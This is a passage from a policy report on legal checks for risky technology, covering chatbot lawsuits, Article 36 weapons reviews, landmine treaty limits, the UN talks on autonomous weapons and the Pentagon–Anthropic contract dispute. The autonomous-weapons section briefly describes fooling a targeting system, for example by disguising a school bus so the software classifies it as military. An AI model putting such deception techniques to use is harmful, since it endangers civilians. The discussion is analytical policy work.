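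A lawsuit also threatens a company with damages and bad publicity at once, so dates alone can't separate their effects. If a newspaper investigation would have alarmed parents just as much, the companies might have made the same changes without any risk of having to pay damages.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is the most substantial change, since it removed the app's main feature for them. It is also the hardest to attribute. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued, but only six weeks after she testified to the Senate (Garcia, 2025) and 16 days after California's governor signed the new law. That law required safeguards such as reminders and suicide-prevention protocols, but didn't ban these chats, so the company went further than it had to. It may have feared more lawsuits, a stricter law or further damage to its reputation.

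The timing of Tesla's Autopilot recall suggests that the regulator prompted it. The road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software's checks that drivers were paying attention. The Benavides verdict came 20 months later, so it can't have caused the recall, although the prospect of such verdicts may have contributed.

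If chatbot companies that nobody had sued made the same changes at the same time, general publicity or the threat of legislation would be a better explanation than the lawsuits. Internal messages from the weeks before each change would be even better evidence. A trial might have made some of Character.AI's messages public, but Garcia's case settled first.

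## Has the duty to review new weapons changed what states build?

People hurt by a chatbot or a car can ask a court to judge the product, but the law relies mostly on governments to judge their own weapons before using them. Few states are known to review their weapons this way, and some of those have restricted how their forces use particular weapons. There is much less public evidence that reviews have changed the weapons themselves.

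### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is one sentence long, and its drafters did not define the main terms. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to carrying it out in 2006. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, applies the article to newer technology. Taken in order, its phrases mean roughly this:

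- *"In the study, development, acquisition or adoption"* covers every stage until a weapon enters service. The guide says a state that builds its own weapons should review the concept, then the prototypes, and in any case finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another government's review.
- *"of a new weapon, means or method of warfare"* includes equipment that helps forces attack, and the ways they plan to use it. An old rifle counts as new if the army has never had it before. Buchan argues that Lavender, an Israeli AI system that marks people as suspected militants for human analysts to check, is a means of warfare because it helps select targets. In his view, software that only helps a ship navigate is not.
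- *"a High Contracting Party"* means a state that has joined the Protocol, so the duty does not fall on the manufacturer. The United States and Israel have not joined but review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that international law obliges it to.
- *"to determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited"* refers to normal or expected use. The reviewer does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. If normal use would be unlawful in some places, the reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions.
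- *"by this Protocol or by any other rule of international law applicable"* brings in general rules, such as the ban on weapons that forces cannot aim at a military target, and every relevant treaty the state has joined. One state may therefore have to reject a cluster bomb that its neighbour can lawfully buy.

The article gives outsiders almost no way to check a state's answer. It prescribes no method, test or penalty. The reviewer does not have to be independent, and Buchan thinks that one official, or even a commander in the field, could do the review with enough legal expertise. States do not have to publish their findings, and according to the ICRC's guide, other parties to the Protocol can ask only about a state's review procedures.

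To address some of these gaps, the guide advises states to let reviewers order their own tests, and it describes buying a weapon without the reviewer's approval as hard to justify. But a government can ignore this advice without breaking Article 36.

### How many states carry out reviews

At a 2016 meeting summarised in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, Gilles Giacca, one of its legal advisers, said that 15 to 20 of the Protocol's 174 parties, about one in ten, were known to run their own reviews. His examples included the United States, which isn't a party. Many other states relied on manufacturers' information or other governments' reviews, which is not enough according to the guide.

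The number does not seem to have grown much since, though the evidence is old. Buchan's figure of fewer than 20 comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist. Some states may also review weapons without telling anyone. Australia has become more open, hosting an expert meeting on the subject in 2023 and publishing its own guide in 2024.

A count of states probably understates the share of new weapons that get reviewed, because it gives the United States the same weight as a country that buys few weapons, and several of the states that run reviews have large arms industries. Even so, the record is poor for a binding duty that is nearly half a century old.

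*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries review new weapons, based on a questionnaire that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent to their governments. Its dates give some idea of whether the Protocol led countries to start these reviews. The American policy and the Swedish review body both date from 1974. Diplomats were negotiating the Protocol by then but did not adopt it until 1977, so the final text of Article 36 cannot explain either. The Netherlands created its commission in 1978, and Britain set up a formal system when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, which is much better evidence that the Protocol mattered. Belgium waited until 2002, and Switzerland did not review weapons systematically until 2007.

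### Who reviews, and on whose evidence

The table shows the nine procedures as the governments described them in 2017.

| Country | Reviewer | When | Source of test data | Effect of a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Defence ministry commission, including a doctor | As early as possible | Manufacturer and programme staff; can run its own tests | Advisory, but usually followed |
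| Germany | Defence ministry steering group | Earliest possible stage, sometimes in phases | Documents supplied to the group; can ask for outside expertise | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | Defence ministry commission, chaired by the Chief of Defence | When a service asks to buy or introduce a weapon | Manufacturer, with extra tests where needed | Minister's decision binds the forces |
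| New Zealand | Head of the defence force's legal services | As soon as the force considers a weapon | Published and classified sources; own tests where appropriate | Stops the weapon |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, advised by a committee | Usually the concept or study phase | Not specified | Advisory; the minister can set it aside |
| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | On request, preferably early | The agency that wants the weapon | Not binding, and the agency can appeal |
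| Switzerland | Lawyers in the defence ministry | Throughout procurement | Manufacturer, with official tests if necessary | Stops the purchase |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre | Varies; may last as long as development | Manufacturer and armed forces; ministry can run its own tests | Not specified; reviewers give written legal advice |
| United States | Authorised defence department lawyer | Any stage before acquisition | No set source; the department has its own test agencies | Stops the acquisition |

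Of the nine states, only Sweden had a reviewer outside the military and the defence ministry, and that reviewer could not stop a weapon on its own authority because its decisions were not binding.

The reviewers also depended heavily on evidence from people who wanted the weapon to pass. The Dutch commission could still tell a manufacturer which tests to run, and the Swedish delegation could ask for more information if the results looked unscientific. But New Zealand seemed to have no national standards for testing weapons, and the US defence department said it tested weapons because this was prudent, not because it thought international law required it.

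The Dutch commission did not usually consider reliability, because procurement staff already checked it to protect their own troops. This makes sense for a rifle that jams, but it is less reassuring for a shell that lands unexploded in a field, where it may endanger a farmer. For this kind of reason, the ICRC's guide includes failure rates among the facts a reviewer should consider.

### What reviews have changed

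The clearest examples in the compendium are restrictions on use. The Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and the conditions bind the armed forces. In Belgium, a military laboratory fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact on a computer. The review commission used such studies to recommend guidelines for soldiers, including safe distances. Following the guidelines makes serious injury less likely but does not change the projectile.

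Such restrictions may change what states build when the restrictions make a weapon less useful, because an army might then buy something else or ask for a different design. The compendium describes no such case and names no weapon that a review stopped.

That may be partly because of how the procedures work. Dutch officials warn the service early when a rejection is likely, so it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A weapon abandoned this way never appears as a rejection. When a project falls short in Sweden, the delegation encourages the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use, so a successful intervention would end in an approval.

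It is also hard for a weapon to fail a review outright. American lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. Most weapons pass because soldiers could use them lawfully somewhere. Germany applies a stricter test that looks for a sufficiently broad range of realistic and lawful uses, but its ministry said that legal grounds alone settle only a few cases. Britain and Germany exclude nuclear weapons from their reviews.

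### How to read the secrecy

Sceptics can cite all of this as evidence that reviews do little. Buchan notes that secrecy has led people to doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all. Most reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely see the conditions reviewers set on its use, let alone learn whether soldiers obey them. If reviews often stopped weapons, we might also expect to hear from companies that had lost contracts, though a company may not want to publicise that a lawyer found its product illegal.

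On a more favourable reading, lawyers have most of their influence before there is a weapon to cancel. American weapon developers may consult them before the formal review starts, when changing a specification costs little and attracts no attention. Governments also have an interest in listening, since they don't want to spend years developing a weapon that the army can't use. Norway also considers rules that it expects will bind it in the near future. A careful review also protects the army's own people, since a commander who uses an unlawful weapon may face prosecution.

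These motives make it more plausible that governments take the reviews seriously, but they also make it harder to give Article 36 the credit, because governments would have the same motives without it.

The favourable reading seems reasonable for the Netherlands, where the minister's decision binds the forces and nearly every approval carries conditions. There is no good reason to extend it to the 150 or more parties not known to run reviews. Annual totals would make it much easier to judge the states in between. A government could publish how many weapons it reviewed, how many requests the services withdrew and how many designs changed, without naming any weapon. Sweden would be a good place to start, because its delegation handles only two or three reviews a year, already reports annually to the government, and must release unclassified documents on request.

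### Why AI makes a review harder

A reviewer can predict roughly what an artillery shell will do when fired from its blast radius, accuracy and effect on the human body. These facts don't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because the proportionality rule compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of that attack. The effects of a weapon that uses software to select targets depend much more on where and when soldiers use it.

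Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, over rough ground and in bad weather. Suppose it misidentifies someone in 2 of 2,000 trials in good conditions and in 6 of 200 trials in bad ones. Its overall error rate in the tests is 0.36%, but its rate in bad conditions is 3%. If half of its encounters in a war happen in bad conditions, it will make errors about 1.6% of the time, more than four times the rate in the tests.

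Buchan suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is accurate enough. This is sensible, but it only works if the testers have covered the conditions that matter. It also helps less against an enemy trying to deceive the system, for example by altering the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) concludes that hacking, deception and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

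Software updates also raise the question of when a weapon needs a new review. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. Buchan disagrees with continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change. For example, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying a defensive cyber program so that it attacks enemy networks would.

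Buchan's rule is easy to apply to those two examples but harder to apply to retraining a neural network. Retraining can have side effects, so the reviewer may have to repeat many of the tests just to find out whether the change was material. Governments are at least aware of the difficulty. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists re-review after modifications and the independence of reviewers among the themes in their proposals.

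Lawyers can't resolve these questions without engineering evidence. Buchan says they don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean. Even good results may be misleading if nobody can explain them. A weapon's correct identifications of combatants so far may be, as Buchan puts it, "more luck than judgement". The weapon may also have learned from incomplete or biased data, and so fail in places unlike those it trained on.

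Buchan would require the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they couldn't, the reviewer might restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it. This would be a strong constraint, since many neural networks would be hard to explain. But Article 36 doesn't specify who has to prove what, so a less cautious state could approve the same weapon because nobody had shown that it was unlawful.

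The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient for autonomous weapons, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of the weapons' design. It wants a new treaty, which governments have been discussing at the United Nations.

### A treaty with numbers in it

The rules on landmines are much more specific. They make a useful comparison because a mine explodes when it detects a person or vehicle, without any human decision at that moment, and the ICRC therefore regards it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. As early as 1907, a treaty on naval mines required them to become harmless once the navy that had laid them lost control of them. States agreed rules for landmines in 1980, soon found them inadequate, and adopted Amended Protocol II in 1996. Its technical annex sets these limits for anti-personnel mines:

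- A mine made after 1 January 1997 must produce a signal on commonly available detectors equivalent to that from at least 8 grams of iron in a single mass.
- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- A backup must deactivate mines that fail to self-destruct, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

The second and third limits apply to all anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance, for instance from aircraft or artillery. They also apply to mines laid by hand, unless the army marks, fences and monitors the minefield. If an army scattered 10,000 mines that only just met the limits, 1,000 would remain after a month and 10 would still work after four months. The backup would have to disable 99% of the mines that had failed to self-destruct.

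Anyone with a mine and a detector can easily check the first limit, including an enemy or a mine-clearance charity. Checking the others takes many more mines. To be 95% confident that the self-destruct mechanism meets the 10% limit, a tester needs 29 mines without a failure, and the same confidence in the one-in-1,000 limit takes about 3,000. The protocol doesn't specify the soil, the temperature or the number of mines to test, and it provides for no inspectors, so it is looser than the American brake standard. But its parties must report each year on what they have done to meet the technical requirements, which is far more than Article 36 requires.

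Some evidence suggests that the first limit changed what producers made. Pakistan, for example, has said that since January 1997 it has made only detectable versions of its hand-laid blast mines. This is the government's own account, but the date matches the treaty's, and an army would have little other reason to make its mines easier for an enemy to find. The self-destruction limits probably required less change from American producers, because the United States already had scatterable mines with self-destruct timers. Governments also allowed themselves to wait up to nine years before making their existing mines detectable.

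We can't tell how much the limits would have changed production elsewhere, because in 1997 an overwhelming majority of states decided that restrictions were not enough and agreed to give up anti-personnel mines. ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) reports that over three-quarters of United Nations members had joined the ban, and that the bans on these mines and on cluster munitions had reduced production even in countries outside them. The 1997 decision is also a reason for caution about numerical limits, since a mine that meets all three can still kill a child the day after it is laid.

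The ICRC thinks weapons treaties have worked best when states banned a weapon before anyone used it, as they did with lasers designed to blind people. Armies find it easier to give up something they do not yet depend on. But because the ban came before anyone had used these lasers, it is hard to know how many armies would have used them without it.

A state can relax a limit even after publishing it. In 2008 the US defence department decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough replacements. Outsiders could see that the department had relaxed its rule because the limit and the date were public. They would find it much harder to notice if a state made its Article 36 reviews less strict.

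## Is a duty to obey the laws of war enough for autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. All the governments discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva accept that the laws of war apply to them. The governments disagree about whether a general duty to obey those laws is enough, or whether a treaty should add specific limits and checks, as Amended Protocol II did for landmines. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which that protocol belongs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

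### The case for relying on existing law

Russia defended the general duty most directly at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He called human control important, but said states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. He also expected autonomous weapons to make war less harmful.

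In a 2018 white paper, the United States made that last argument in more detail, saying that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Suppose soldiers watching a road mistake 4 in every 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, while an autonomous munition mistakes 1 in 100. A treaty that banned the munition would then leave civilians worse off. The existing duty to take precautions requires commanders to choose the feasible means that causes the least incidental harm, so it could favour the munition.

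India argued for flexibility at the same meeting, saying that rules have to keep pace with the technology and should neither stigmatise it nor impede legitimate research.

The argument about accuracy is good if the error rates are right, but armies will rarely know what those rates are in a real war. The argument also depends on the new weapon not leading to more attacks. If the munition is so cheap that an army fires at four times as many vehicles, it will hit as many civilian vehicles as the soldiers did.

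In Geneva, the United States was less dismissive of new text than Russia was. The US delegate wanted the talks to keep working out how existing rules apply and "what specific measures states should implement" to comply with them. The delegate proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not ask for new prohibitions.

### The case for specific limits

Austria's delegate warned the meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. If two armies tested the same drone, one might reject it for misidentifying 3% of civilians while the other accepted it. Because the law sets no acceptable error rate, both could sincerely claim to respect the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a third government would find it very hard to prove either of them wrong.

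The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to settle some of these questions in advance. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two limits, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. Even if the weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, it might attack soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

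The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes.

The main objection to both limits is that they would forbid some attacks that existing law allows. But they would be easier to apply than a judgement about each attack. An engineer could check whether any of a weapon's target profiles described a person. However, the army would have to grant access to the software, and it could add a new profile in a later update.

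### What the December 2025 draft would have required

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on a text that could become the basis of a treaty. By December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed on most of the wording in its *Rolling text* (2025). The text was to be a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", so none of it was binding yet.

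Its opening parts define an autonomous weapon and confirm that humanitarian law applies to it. The prohibitions follow:

- States may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law. These bans exist already.
- They may not use one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The Red Cross regards this as a practical expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It is the most useful of the prohibitions for testers, because it directs them to a property of the weapon that they can study. But it leaves open how accurately they must be able to predict the effects.
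- They may not use one against civilians or civilian objects, which they may not attack with any weapon.
- They "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. This clause reaches the builder as well as the soldier, but it depends on the same judgement about compliance as the first.

The draft then calls human judgement and control "needed" and lists ways states "should" ensure them. States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning, and be able to switch it off in time.

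These measures could reduce harm even if the weapon's accuracy stayed the same. If a munition chooses a wrong target in 1% of its engagements, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten engagements and about 63% over a hundred. A cap on engagements would therefore limit the damage from a fault that testers had missed. However, the draft sets no maximum number of engagements, area or duration, so each army would set its own.

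The draft sets out the checks in a later part, again using "should". States should review the weapon's legality, and review it again after a modification that significantly affects how it selects or attacks targets. They should test it, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", train its operators, and reduce bias in its data. The draft does not specify how many trials to run, what failure rate is acceptable or who should judge the results.

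Legal review is an odd item in that list, because Article 36 already obliges parties to Additional Protocol I to carry it out. The drafters dealt with this by writing that states should do these things "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked them to remove that phrase because it wanted the whole list to become legally binding.

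The draft's last part, on accountability, returns to "must". It requires states to have ways to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken the law. These would help others notice and trace harm, but they are internal, and the draft gives outsiders no right to see the findings.

The draft was firmest when it repeated existing law, but weakest on how anyone would find out whether a weapon complied. A government could still have used the list of checks to question an ally or a supplier, because asking "did you simulate this weapon in a city?" would have been easier than asking whether the weapon was lawful.

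### What diplomats changed in September 2026

The text became more demanding at first, then less demanding. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 version required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and covered traceability and explainability. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

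The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after major changes in the last week. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that in the final 15 hours of negotiation American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) attributes the reporting to the Washington Post and adds that references to ethical considerations and to human review of AI-selected targets were also removed.

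Diplomats' public statements support much of this account without naming those responsible. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France, which supported the report, listed several subjects left for later, three of which concerned checks.

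| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | States "should" do it | "Must" in the text hours before adoption |
| Review after a modification | "Should", if the effect is significant | Missing, according to France |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission | "Should" | Missing, according to France |
| Testing | "Should", with realistic simulations | Technical characteristics of tests missing, according to France |
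| Ethical considerations | "Should" give them due regard | Missing, according to Panama |

Some states thought they were conceding little when the text's wording on legal review changed from "should" to "must", though the change looks like an important gain for those who wanted binding checks. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's session, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that every "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. It specifically named the paragraph on legal reviews. On that reading, "must" requires Türkiye to do only what other law already requires.

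Türkiye also denied that the references to human judgement created any new standard or required constant human control. It asked that nobody read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. An outside expert would probably need both the code and the data to check how a weapon selects targets.

The new definition may widen what reviews cover, perhaps by accident. It covers a combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without human intervention. The chair of the talks stated for the record that a system's capability matters, rather than its intended purpose. A builder therefore cannot escape the definition by describing an autonomous mode as a backup.

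The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording could also cover sensors and data-processing software that only supply data to a network of weapons. Those components might then need an Article 36 review. But if the network can use different sensors from one day to the next, it is hard to know which combination the lawyers should review.

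Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a good enough basis for a treaty. The US delegate was more positive and praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. The delegate said the group had simply needed more time on the review of modified weapons.

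### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding agreement.

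Løvold (2026) tracks the proposal's wording through the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which supports new law on these weapons. He blames both countries but describes Russia's objections in the most detail. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument".

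The majority then kept making concessions. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seem to have understood. It later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations.

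The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) presents the outcome as a step towards an agreement, while Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stresses that the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding one.

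Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more for what the experts write than its objection to "negotiate". Without the phrase, the mandate no longer commits them to setting any limits, so they could spend two years producing a longer statement that existing law applies. The word "negotiate" would have signalled that a treaty was the aim, but Russia could still have vetoed any treaty at the end.

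The majority could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but the mine ban's effect on countries outside it suggests that a new treaty might still achieve something. South Africa and South Korea, among others, warned against splitting the talks, because rules for these weapons are much less useful if the states that build them do not take part.

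### What the United States requires of itself

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves every target.

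The directive adds checks to the legal review that American weapons already receive. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. It must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". If machine learning or another change alters how it operates, the department must test it again.

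Senior officials, including the department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a base or ship under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement when the military need is urgent. Paul Scharre, in an annotated copy of the 2023 text published by the American research institute CNAS (2023), welcomes an addition that gives the review process the "bureaucratic machinery" it needs.

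In this report's terms, the directive is mostly a management-based rule. It requires failures to be "minimized" but sets no maximum failure rate, and the officials who decide whether a weapon complies work for the department that wants it. But the directive divides the decision among offices with different interests and requires a test at which an engineer can raise doubts. The procedure could also influence designs even if no weapon were rejected, because a programme manager who wants to avoid senior review has a reason to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets.

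There is little public evidence of whether that happens. The department does not publish a list of weapons that passed or failed senior review, or the changes officials requested. As with Article 36, outsiders can see the procedure but not its results. The department can also rewrite the directive without the consent of Congress or other countries, just as it dropped its deadline on cluster munitions.

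The directive helps explain the American position in Geneva. The United States already requires realistic testing at home, and new tests after significant changes, so it evidently considers such checks workable. Its objection is more likely about who specifies them. The Pentagon can waive or reinterpret its own policy in an emergency, but it could not do so as easily with a treaty that other governments also interpret.

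### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The same disagreement arose in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The military was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on classified networks under terms that restricted some uses. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to most military work but wanted to keep two exceptions, for "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons".

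Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the exceptions in a public statement on 26 February. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were not reliable enough to power them, so using them would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. He did not argue that such weapons were illegal, and said they might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

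The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But he said the department would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The principle behind this is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a system will still work if the supplier dislikes the operation.

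If the Pentagon and Anthropic meant what they said, they largely agreed about what the military should do with autonomous weapons for now, but disagreed about who would decide when the models were good enough. Suppose tests found that a weapon running on Claude misidentified 3% of people in bad weather. The law sets no acceptable rate, so Pentagon lawyers could approve the weapon with conditions, and under "any lawful use" Anthropic would have had no contractual right to object. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could have stopped the project on its own engineers' doubts alone.

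The disagreement over the surveillance exception was different because the two sides seemed to mean different things by mass surveillance. Parnell described it as already illegal, while Amodei was worried about legal forms of it. A neutral inspector could have determined whether a particular weapon met an agreed error rate, but not what the law on buying personal data ought to be.

Both kinds of disagreement also appear in Geneva. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would change what the law permits. Requirements for testing and repeated review would mainly change how states establish that they are complying, and a government could accept them without giving up any lawful attack. Resistance to these requirements is therefore harder to justify on military grounds, although tests take time and an army may not want rivals to learn what it tests for.

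OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published part of the text. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This exception is much narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites on testing, does not require it for every strike.

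OpenAI said it had other protections. The contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so in the company's view a later relaxation of the directive would not loosen the contract. The models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. OpenAI also keeps control of its safety software and has staff with security clearances involved. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI accepted the government's definition of lawful use but can still see some of what the government does. It might not act on what it sees, because that would mean accusing a major customer of breaking the law.

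The Pentagon meanwhile designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had issued it under two different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

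The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This makes it harder to rely on suppliers to check how armies use AI, because a company that can monitor or restrict its model may also be able to interfere with it. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether an autonomous weapon running on Claude would be lawful.

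## What must developers of general-purpose AI show, and has this changed what they do?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide when an AI model is good enough for a weapon. For most civilian uses, the law leaves that decision to the developer but requires it to document its reasons. The European Union and California already require this for the most capable models, and New York will from January 2027. These are mostly management-based rules, although New York's law was originally centred on a broad outcome rule.

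### Who sets the test and who checks the answer

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then meet the duties in Article 55, which include evaluating the model under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*), but the article doesn't name the protocols.

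The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail in its chapter on safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

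California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and fines them if they don't follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do much the same. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

AI companies have also made voluntary promises to the federal government. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

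| | Result required | Evidence required | Who chooses the method | Who examines it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Mitigation of systemic risks, to no stated level | Model evaluations, including documented adversarial tests | Developer, within the "state of the art" | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice | Risks that are acceptable under the developer's own criteria | Framework, a report on each model, and outside evaluation with exceptions | Developer, within the Code's steps | The Commission's AI Office | None of its own, but falling short may breach Article 55 |
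| SB 53 | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Published framework | Developer | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
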